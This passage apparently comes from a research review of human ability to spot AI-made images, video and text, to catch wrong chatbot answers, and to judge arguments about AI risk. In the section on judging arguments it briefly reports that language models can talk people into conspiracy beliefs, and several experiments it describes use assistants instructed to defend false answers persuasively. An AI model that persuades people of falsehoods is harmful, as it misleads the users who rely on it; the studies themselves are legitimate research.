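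| Medium | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people did not do significantly better than chance. This doesn't show that people were guessing, since the interval for audio is wide enough that listeners could be usually wrong or right five times out of six. The result also depends on the statistic. When they pooled odds ratios instead of accuracies, they got 0.64, which corresponds to 39% correct and is significantly below chance.

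Individual studies from this period also disagree. *As Good As A Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,276 people on images, sound and video from before March 2024, and found an average accuracy close to 50%. Participants did worse on images with human faces than on other images. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse in about 287,000 answers to Microsoft's online Real or Not quiz. Players were right 62% of the time, and did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. In a third study, with 50,444 participants and images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, people recognised 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones.

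The results disagree partly because of who took part. The 12,500 people who played Microsoft's quiz chose to do so, and people who enjoy spotting fakes may be better at it than the public. The results also disagree because the researchers used different fakes. Frank and colleagues used fake faces from a collection that its makers had screened by hand for obvious flaws. Such screening lowers scores, and a careful forger would also screen out flawed images.

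### Newer generators

How well people can spot AI-made images depends heavily on the generator. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had six image generators imitate each photograph and kept even the poor results. 136 volunteers with no forensic training judged 20 images each. They were right 64.8% of the time on average, but their accuracy varied widely between generators.

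| Generator | Share of its images that people recognised as AI-made |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% |
| Flux 2 Max | 51.0% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 83.1% |
| Qwen Image Plus | 93.0% |

Participants in Tan and colleagues' study could distinguish Gemini 3 Pro's images from real photographs, but only weakly. They called 48.5% of the Gemini images synthetic, compared with 35.8% of the real photographs. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, these rates would have been about the same. Tan and colleagues describe the results for the two strongest generators as indistinguishable from chance because they are close to 50%, but results for synthetic images alone should be compared with the rate at which participants called real photographs synthetic.

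The errors on real photographs may be the more worrying part of the result. Participants rejected 51% of the genuine receipts, so a shop or insurer that relied on judgements like these would turn away many honest customers.

Four recent studies tested whether people can tell AI-made video from real video. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 US adults silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips, using Veo 3 and two other systems. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judged 22 clips. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used the most videos. Its reviewers judged nearly 18,000, including real videos and videos from nine generation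 sources, and could also answer "uncertain", which did not count as correct.

| Study | Generated clips recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | about 57% | 64% |
| *Reality Perception Gap* | 44.5% | 66.9% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60.3% | 71.9% |

In *Reality Perception Gap*, average accuracy across real and fake items was about 56%, slightly better than chance, yet more than half of the fakes passed as real. In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants answered "AI" for about 57% of the generated clips and 36% of the real ones, or 46% of all clips, when half were generated. These averages don't support the general bias that the researchers report towards assuming that clips are synthetic. That bias appeared only for nature scenes, where people took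 about half of the genuine footage for AI. Participants recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from a written description alone.

Portraits are an exception to these modest scores. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 web users on faces from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and participants averaged 85% accuracy. Many said they looked for a painting-like appearance or odd texture, and those who did were somewhat more accurate. The high score may therefore depend on a visual style that later generators may not share. On phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age. The decline was less than half as steep on computers, so small screens may account for some of older participants' difficulty.

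Outside an experiment, people could ask an AI for help. The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested never classified a real photograph as synthetic, but they detected only 6% of Gemini 3 Pro's images on average. Later models do better, at least on faces. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was right 88.6% of the time overall, level with people in their twenties. The model recognised all 132 generated portraits it saw, but misclassified 23% of the real photographs.

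The newer figures for text and voices still cover fairly old systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Both figures need to be compared with how often people correctly recognise the real thing. An 80% rate for clones would mean people had no ability to tell the two apart if they also recognised the real speaker 80% of the time, but some ability if they recognised the real speaker 95% of the time.

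### Do people know how good they are?

*Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*, Verasight's November 2025 poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 71% were at least "somewhat confident" that they could recognise AI-generated videos. In an experiment the same month, Xue and colleagues asked people to predict how many clips they would get right. The average prediction was 61.9%, and the average score was 62.5%. Someone who expects to be right six times out of ten might reasonably describe that as "somewhat confident", so the poll result does not necessarily show overconfidence.

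Participants overrated themselves relative to others. On average they placed themselves at the 63rd percentile of American adults, while the average for all adults is the 50th. Some of this gap could be justified if people who take online surveys are better than most at spotting AI videos.

Xue and colleagues also found that the lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right after predicting 59%, while the top quarter got 82% right after predicting only 64%. They see this as consistent with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least able people overrate themselves the most. Luck could also explain it, because each person judged only 18 clips. If everyone had the same ability, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 14. Luck could therefore account for up to 70% of the variance in scores, and many people in the bottom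 quarter may just have been unlucky. If luck did account for 70%, then on a second test the bottom quarter would score about 57% and the top quarter about 68%, close to the 59% and 64% they had predicted.

Individual predictions were still poor. Their standard deviation was 19 points, whereas the same calculation gives about 7.5 points for true ability. Many people therefore expected to do much better or much worse than they were likely to, although the errors cancelled out on average.

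*Gen Z's Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You'd Expect* (Dozier, 2026), an article in The Nation, describes a test in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll. Respondents saw two stock photographs of faces and two portraits from Nano Banana 2, a newer Google image generator. Most young respondents were confident that they could detect AI content, but Dozier writes that 80% of them could identify AI images only half of the time. *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (Yale Youth Poll, 2026) gives the sample as 2,008 registered voters aged 18 to 34. That is ample for a poll, but the test was very short, with only two generated faces.

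Dozier's sentence is also ambiguous. If it means that 80% recognised at most one of the two generated faces, the result is close to the 75% expected from coin-tossing. If it means that 80% recognised exactly one, coin-tossing would produce 50%, and the figure is probably higher because one face was easy and the other hard. On either reading, the young people did badly with these particular faces, but the test results don't show which of them were overconfident.

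Confidence ratings are more informative when people give one for each item. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from about 30% when participants chose 2 on a seven-point confidence scale to 82% when they chose 7. Participants were probably still overconfident overall, since their average rating of 5.2 corresponds to about 85% certainty on the researchers' conversion, while their accuracy was 65%. They never stated a percentage themselves, so the size of that gap depends on the conversion.

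### Does training help?

Somoray, Miller and Holmes, in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed attempts to improve detection and found mixed results. Diel and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 65% across such attempts, significantly above chance. That figure covers help from an AI, training with feedback, and videos that exaggerate a fake's flaws, so it does not show how well teaching alone works.

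Whether training helps people spot AI-made images depends on the kind of training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reviews earlier experiments in which written checklists without examples made no significant difference, while pointing out flaws in actual images helped, though often with a drawback. In one experiment, accuracy on generated faces rose by nearly 20 percentage points, but accuracy on real faces fell by 5.

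After a 30-minute training session in 2024, the accuracy of the 32 US intelligence analysts in the study rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Their accuracy on real images rose by 14 points, though the interval for that figure is wide, from 0.7 to 27.7 points. Because every analyst took the training halfway through, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of training from that of practice. Practice alone probably did little, since Tan and colleagues' untrained participants were no better on their last five images than on their first five.

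A larger concern is that such training may become outdated. The analysts learned to look for malformed hands, plastic-looking skin and garbled lettering in images from 2024 or earlier. Newer generators make fewer of these mistakes, so someone who still relies on the old signs could become more confident that an image without them is real, just as fakes without them become common.

### From the laboratory to everyday life

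People could be more or less accurate in everyday life than in these experiments. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where people examine suspicious images together, points out that most experiments use fixed items and tell people to look for fakes. Someone scrolling through a news feed gets no such warning and may never consider whether an image is fake. But they can see who posted it, search for other pictures of the event or ask friends.

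The share of fakes also differs. Suppose that one image in ten is AI-generated, and that people are as good at spotting fakes as Tan and colleagues' participants. Out of 1,000 images, they would flag about 65 of the 100 fakes, but also about 322 of the 900 real photographs. About five in six of the images they flagged would be real. In an experiment where half of the images are fake, about two in three of the images they flagged would be fake.

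### Origin and truth

Even perfect detection would show only where an item came from, but that is sometimes enough to decide whether to believe it. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services. If staff had known that the image was synthetic, they would have had no reason to think that the bridge was damaged.

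In other cases, origin is a poor guide to whether content is true. A genuine photograph of a flood misleads people if the caption gives the wrong year. An AI-generated diagram of the heart can be accurate, and an AI-written summary of a report can be fairer than a journalist's. A person who rejected everything made by AI would score 100% on a detection test but would reject many true claims as well as false ones. For the same reason, readers cannot tell from an AI label whether to believe the content.

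People who ask a chatbot about a headache or a tax rule already know that an AI wrote the answer. Even a high score on a test of spotting AI-made text doesn't show whether they would notice a mistake in that answer.

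## Can people tell when an AI's answer is wrong?

Someone who asks a chatbot a question can misjudge the answer by accepting a wrong one, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting a right one, which is called underreliance.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured all four outcomes. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question of this kind asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but many people think of ten. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions.

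| When people consulted the chatbot | Its answer was right | Its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They followed it | 92.7% | 79.8% (overreliance) |
| They overrode it | 7.3% (underreliance) | 20.2% |

These rates give a d' of about 0.62 and a c of about −1.14, so participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones but leaned strongly towards accepting the AI's answer. People in Berger and colleagues' data leaned towards rejecting it. The two results are compatible, because Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which a person's own first answer differed from the AI's. Shaw and Nave's participants had chosen to ask for help, and some would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

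The 79.8% therefore overstates how many people the chatbot misled. It is more informative to compare with the people who had no chatbot, who got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If these figures held for other error rates, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, even if people rarely noticed its errors.

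### Why overreliance and underreliance need separate scores

Suppose a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and a warning label makes users accept 70% of its answers instead of 90%, with the same drop for right and wrong answers. Users now accept seven of the ten wrong answers instead of nine, so the label would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance. But users also reject 27 right answers instead of nine, which means the label causes 18 mistakes and prevents only two.

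Few studies can show whether people recognize when an AI's answer is wrong. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 experiments on how people deal with AI errors and listed only one as measuring discrimination and response bias. They distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most of the experiments recorded only whether people relied on the answer, so it is unclear whether those who relied on a wrong answer 
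didn't check it or checked it and missed the error.

Scoring right and wrong AI answers separately can also show when people get better at telling them apart. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, half of the participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they had asked for, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed 92.2% of the right ones, compared with 87.6%. Their d' was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the control group. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

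### How researchers plant wrong answers

Waiting for a chatbot to make mistakes is slow, so most researchers arrange them. They can instruct the model to give a wrong answer, as Shaw and Nave did, or run it repeatedly and save one right and one wrong answer to each question. Either method lets them show some people the right answer and others the wrong answer to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain any difference between the groups. Other researchers choose questions that the model tends to get wrong on its own.

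The drawback is that planted errors are far more common in experiments than real errors are in everyday use. Participants who are used to good chatbots may be too trusting when half of the answers are wrong, although the same trust would serve them well in everyday use. Planted errors may also be unusual in kind, because a model told to defend a falsehood can argue for it more skilfully, or less coherently, than a model that has made a mistake without being told to.

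### The decision to check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, looked at what people do when checking is easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which answered three correctly and three incorrectly. One question asked which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which passed the test later but became more famous for it. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

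Participants' odds of giving a right final answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. For each standard deviation of extra trust in chatbots, the odds of a right final answer were about 1.7 times as high when the chatbot was right, but 0.7 times as high when it was wrong. Over all six questions, the two effects cancelled out. Trust seems to have affected how readily people accepted answers, rather than how well they told good answers from bad. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

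Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. 82 participants opened ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never opened one. People were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Visiting more ordinary websites had no detectable effect on accuracy. That result may not hold for everyday questions, because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so participants who searched would often have found the same mistake.

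People who opened more AI sources were more accurate on average. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI sources, so people who consult a second AI may simply be better at such questions. Participants who said they were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not detectably less accurate when it was right.

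Half of the participants had a chatbot that used emojis and enthusiastic phrases. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this warmth made people agree more with wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost the same size and only just missed statistical significance. If warmth has any effect, it probably makes people somewhat more accepting of all answers, right or wrong. The sample is also unusual, since most people who started the survey left on learning that they had to install the extension.

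### The British medical trial

The British medical trial described at the start compared people using a chatbot, people using their ordinary resources, and the models alone. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the models alone were better than the people using them at identifying relevant conditions and choosing what to do. The people using a chatbot did no better than those using their ordinary resources.

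Poor judgement of the chatbot's answers is only one possible reason. The models working alone had the full written scenario, whereas a person using a chatbot had to decide which symptoms to mention. The participant who left out the sudden start of the headache, for example, made that mistake before the chatbot answered. Other participants may have ignored good advice or followed bad advice. The final choices don't distinguish between these failures, so the trial measures how useful the chatbots were to the public but not how well the public judged their answers.

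Much better models than GPT-4o have appeared since the trial. A newer chatbot could prevent the omission by asking when the headache began, which would narrow the gap between models and users even if people were no better at judging answers. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with people to find out whether this has happened, because a higher score for the model alone would not show it.

### Long explanations and misplaced confidence

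In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this judgement on its own. They showed 301 Americans questions that a model had already answered, along with its explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The answers, including the wrong ones, came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and from GPT-4o mini for trivia questions.

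The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, which users normally do not see. For a multiple-choice question this is the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer relative to the others. They then measured how well both kinds of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

AUC = probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one

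An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC of its internal confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models had information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers. If confidence follows a bell curve, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d' of about 0.3.

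People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure of, and the models got only 50% to 63% of these questions right. Someone who expected the models to do as well as they usually did would have looked overconfident in them.

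A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. Some participants saw answers with no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none.

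The experiments suggest a partial remedy, which is to match the model's wording to its internal confidence, for instance by using "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the two matched, people's calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. They knew the model's answer was doubtful but had no better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

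All three models are now obsolete, and current ones would answer many more of these questions correctly. People's confidence, which was too high for GPT-3.5, might be about right for current models. The effect of length is less likely to have gone away, since it depends on how people read.

### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

The four outcomes don't include declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time.

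In one experiment, people who could consult the AI declined to answer 3% of the questions, compared with 44% for people without it. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten for a wrong one made them ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without it. Showing the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now do, had about the same effect as letting people ask for it.

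Sensible delegation could still explain the result, although Marcoccia and colleagues rule it out because the advice was usually wrong. The participants did not know this, and if chatbots had usually been right when they used them before, it was reasonable to expect the same here. It is more worrying that people became so sure of answers they could not check.

### What surveys add

Most Americans know that AI makes mistakes. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Of these, 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 68% rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Just over half (53%) had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 18% believed that a well-written prompt always produces the truth, though 31% neither agreed nor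 disagreed.

General warnings about AI errors have little effect, perhaps because a user who knows that errors occur still doesn't know which answers contain them. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three kinds of task.

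Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in May 2026, in which 15% said they always checked AI answers against another source, 18% said they did so most of the time, 11% rarely and 9% never. The press release concludes that fewer than a third of users check consistently. But it describes the 15% as a share of Americans, and a third of Americans have never used a chatbot. If all these percentages are shares of the whole public, about half of users say they check always or most of the time.

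The poll also found that 58% of people who use AI several times a day had acted on its advice in the past week without checking. This need not mean they are careless, because heavy users have many chances to skip a check. Somebody who acted on 30 answers a week and had a 95% chance of checking each one would still leave at least one unchecked in about four weeks out of five. Daily users were more likely than the public to say that they always checked (34%). People may overstate how often they check, and Yazan and colleagues' recordings suggest that even those who check often don't focus on the answers that need it.

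### Will better models solve the problem?

People might not need to notice errors once AI systems hardly make any, though the usual objection is that people check less as errors become rarer.

The best evidence for the objection comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, people discussed five science, logic and probability questions with an assistant that the researchers had told which answer to defend. In one experiment, a good record made the assistant's false answer more persuasive, but only when people could see the record. The assistant, GPT-4.5, ended by arguing against an answer that the participant had got right and was very sure of. Participants gave up their right answer 67% of the time if they had learned that the assistant was right on all four earlier questions, and 21% of the time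 if they had learned that it was wrong on all four. Without feedback on the earlier questions, the figures were 38% when the assistant had been right and 48% when it had been wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

People accepted 83% of GPT-5's answers in the first conversation, before it had a track record. They accepted 90% of its final answers when all its earlier answers had been correct, and 55% when half had been wrong. The clearest effect was that visible errors reduced trust, so better models might keep people's trust mainly by making fewer visible errors.

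Even so, the benefit of fewer errors can outweigh the loss of vigilance. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people accepted a false final answer 71% of the time when half the earlier answers had been wrong and 96% of the time when all of them had been right. Suppose those rates applied to an AI that was wrong on 50 out of 100 questions and to a better one that was wrong on five. Users would accept about 36 wrong answers from the first and about five from the second, because the acceptance rate was already high and had little room to rise.

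If people who check carefully stop checking once an AI improves, more of its errors can get through than before. For example, a nurse might catch 95% of an AI's errors in drug doses. If the AI makes ten errors in a thousand doses, about one wrong dose in two thousand reaches a patient. If a new version makes only one error in a thousand and the nurse stops checking, one in a thousand reaches a patient, twice as many as before. None of the experiments above used an AI that was wrong so rarely, so they don't show how quickly people would stop checking one. People may also ask better models more questions, and about more serious matters. In the Morning Consult poll, 28% of adults had asked a chatbot about a symptom or a medicine in the past week, and 21% had asked a legal question.

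The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had failed, but current models answered most of them correctly. The questions that still caused trouble depended on fine details or conflicting sources. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right. All three failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, and few users could have corrected them from memory.

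People also lack good cues when they know little about the subject. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people were fairly sensitive to contradictions within an answer but less sensitive to whether it was false. A model that contradicted itself less often would give people less of the cue they use best. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, participants were unsure about the final question, and the assistant was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood. Participants were much more confident about the opening question, where they accepted 84% of true answers and 57% of false ones. This is only indirect evidence about models that know more than their users, but it suggests that people need some knowledge of the subject to tell a good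 argument from a bad one.

AI systems might help users judge answers, for instance by stating how confident they are or by debating each other in front of a human judge. The internal model confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured predicted errors better than their participants' judgement did, but it would still miss errors made with high confidence.

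## Can people tell a strong argument about AI risk from a weak one?

An argument that AI might destroy humanity can't be checked against a known answer, so researchers mostly record whether people change their minds after hearing it. In a pilot by Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after about three minutes of educational material. That shows the material was persuasive, but bad material can be persuasive too. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that they can also talk people into them.

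A better test is whether strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones for the same conclusion. If both are equally persuasive, people are just inclined to accept whatever they read. Researchers can test this by showing some respondents a control argument, one that is irrelevant or flawed, and comparing its effect with that of the real arguments. Few studies of AI risk have included such a control.

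### The AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace and Nathan Young used a control argument in a small American survey. They recruited about 570 people through Positly, an online platform for finding study participants, and polled them in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Grace described the survey in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024).

Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose much of its power. The average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. Each participant then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. Ten were real arguments. The eleventh was introduced in the same words, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

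The table groups the arguments by how much they raised people's estimates.

| Effect on estimates | Argument | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Top three | Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic |
| | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them |
| | Speed | Events will move too fast for humans to make real choices |
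| Middle three | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will have abilities superior to ours |
| | Competent non-aligned agents | People will build very capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare |
| | Inferiority | AI will make better decisions than humans, who will hand over control |
| Bottom five | Black boxes | Developers do not understand how AI systems work, so unwanted effects are more likely |
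| | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify kinds of competition that can leave everyone worse off |
| | Large impacts | AI will have large impacts, and these generally bring large risks |
| | Music (control) | AI may contribute substantially to music production |
| | Expert opinion | Relevant experts take the risk seriously, with estimates such as 5% |

The music argument ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top in how compelling people rated it. All eleven arguments had average ratings between 2 and 3. Grace calls this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell real arguments from noise.

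The ratings are ambiguous evidence. One reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* commented that the control is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music. Someone who gave it 4 out of 5 may have agreed with it without thinking it showed any danger. The changes in people's estimates are less ambiguous. By that measure, the music argument did badly, as it should have, and so did the three real arguments that Grace and Young considered weakest (black boxes, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts). These four arguments were all in the bottom five, which would happen about once in 66 times if the ranking were random. This is the survey's best evidence that people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, although it relies on Grace and Young's own opinion of which arguments are weak.

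The argument from expert opinion came last, although people who warn about AI often cite experts. Several readers thought the 5% figure was the reason. A participant who started at 24% and then learned that experts say 5% had a good reason to lower their estimate, even though the argument was meant to raise it. Researchers who count only increases as good judgement would misjudge such participants.

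In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Under the second-species argument, for example, AI Impacts noted that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates had rated the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

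A split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the 21 participants made a mistake depends on how good the counterarguments were. One reader of the list found them consistently bad, which would mean that weak objections outweighed stronger arguments, but the participants may have judged well if that reader is wrong.

In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

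The answer format probably affected people's estimates more than the argument they read. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some chose from buttons with ranges such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers much more often, both up and down, presumably because a slider is hard to put back in exactly the same place. People with buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. Young suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. AI Impacts converted each range to roughly its geometric mean, which turns 5–25% into about 11%. The overall median was also 11%, so it may partly reflect that button.

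### What 45 people per argument can show

With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one. Suppose that the changes in their estimates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two arguments is then

15 × √(1/45 + 1/45) ≈ 3.2 points

One argument would therefore have to beat another by more than six points before the difference could be distinguished from chance. If all eleven were equally persuasive, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about seven points between the highest and lowest scores.

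To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points at the usual 5% significance level, a survey would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 2² ≈ 880 people per argument

or about 9,700 people for all eleven. The assumed 15 points may be too high, since about two-thirds of participants did not change their answers at all. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the survey would still need about 390 people per argument, almost nine times as many as it had.

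Pooling the ten real arguments does not help much, because the music group still has only 45 people. The real arguments' average effect was only 1.3 points, and it would have to exceed the music group's by about 4.6 points for the survey to detect a difference. The finding that more people went up than down is also weakly supported. In a sample of 500, about 100 people went up and 75 went down, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. So the survey cannot show that people are unable to tell real arguments from irrelevant ones.

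A two-point difference is a reasonable target. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies that compared two versions of a message, such as a story and a plain statement. The typical effect was a correlation of about 0.10, or a gap of about three points if the standard deviation is 15. The version that was more persuasive on average was not reliably more persuasive in each new study. But most of these comparisons concerned a message's form, and the quality of its reasoning might matter more.

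Argument strength clearly matters on some everyday topics. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) gave Germans different reasons to support rebuilding a railway line. Readers who learned that the journey would be half an hour shorter rated the plan 3.75 out of 5 on average. Readers who learned only that the line would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration rated it 2.70. That gap is more than one standard deviation, so fewer than 60 people per group were enough to detect it. When Schellens, Šorm and colleagues asked laypeople to rank arguments by strength and explain their rankings, the laypeople used general criteria from informal logic.

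So people without training can tell some strong arguments from weak ones. But the weak arguments for the railway were true and relevant, and were weak only because they mentioned smaller benefits. Anyone who has taken a train can see that saving half an hour matters more than a slightly quieter ride. It is harder to decide whether the elephants and beetles refute the second-species argument, because a person has to work out why humans dominate other animals and whether the same reason would apply to AI.

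### Essays and a live event

Longer arguments might give people more to judge. For *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked roughly 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, which he assigned by the last digit of their birth dates. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

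Average concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, and about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. The four essays did not differ significantly in their effect. Readers also rated separate steps of the argument, such as whether AI would reach human level before 2100 and whether humans would lose to a hostile superintelligence. The essays emphasised different steps, but Alexander found little evidence that any essay was especially persuasive on particular steps. He suggests that people who became more worried overall may have raised their answers to everything. If so, they were responding more to the essay's general message than to its reasoning, but the data were too noisy to be sure.

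One commenter objected that readers could easily tell which essays were meant to persuade them, and may have raised their answers out of politeness. The readers had also chosen to read Alexander's blog, and 60% already knew the subject fairly well. A more basic limitation is that all four AI essays were serious attempts to make the case, so the experiment had no weak argument about AI to compare them with. It shows only that essays about AI risk persuade people more than an essay about something else.

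Soares's Harvard event had no comparison of any kind. The median estimate rose one band, from about 50% to about 70%, but Kestin and Soares report a smaller rise in the mean, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
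| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

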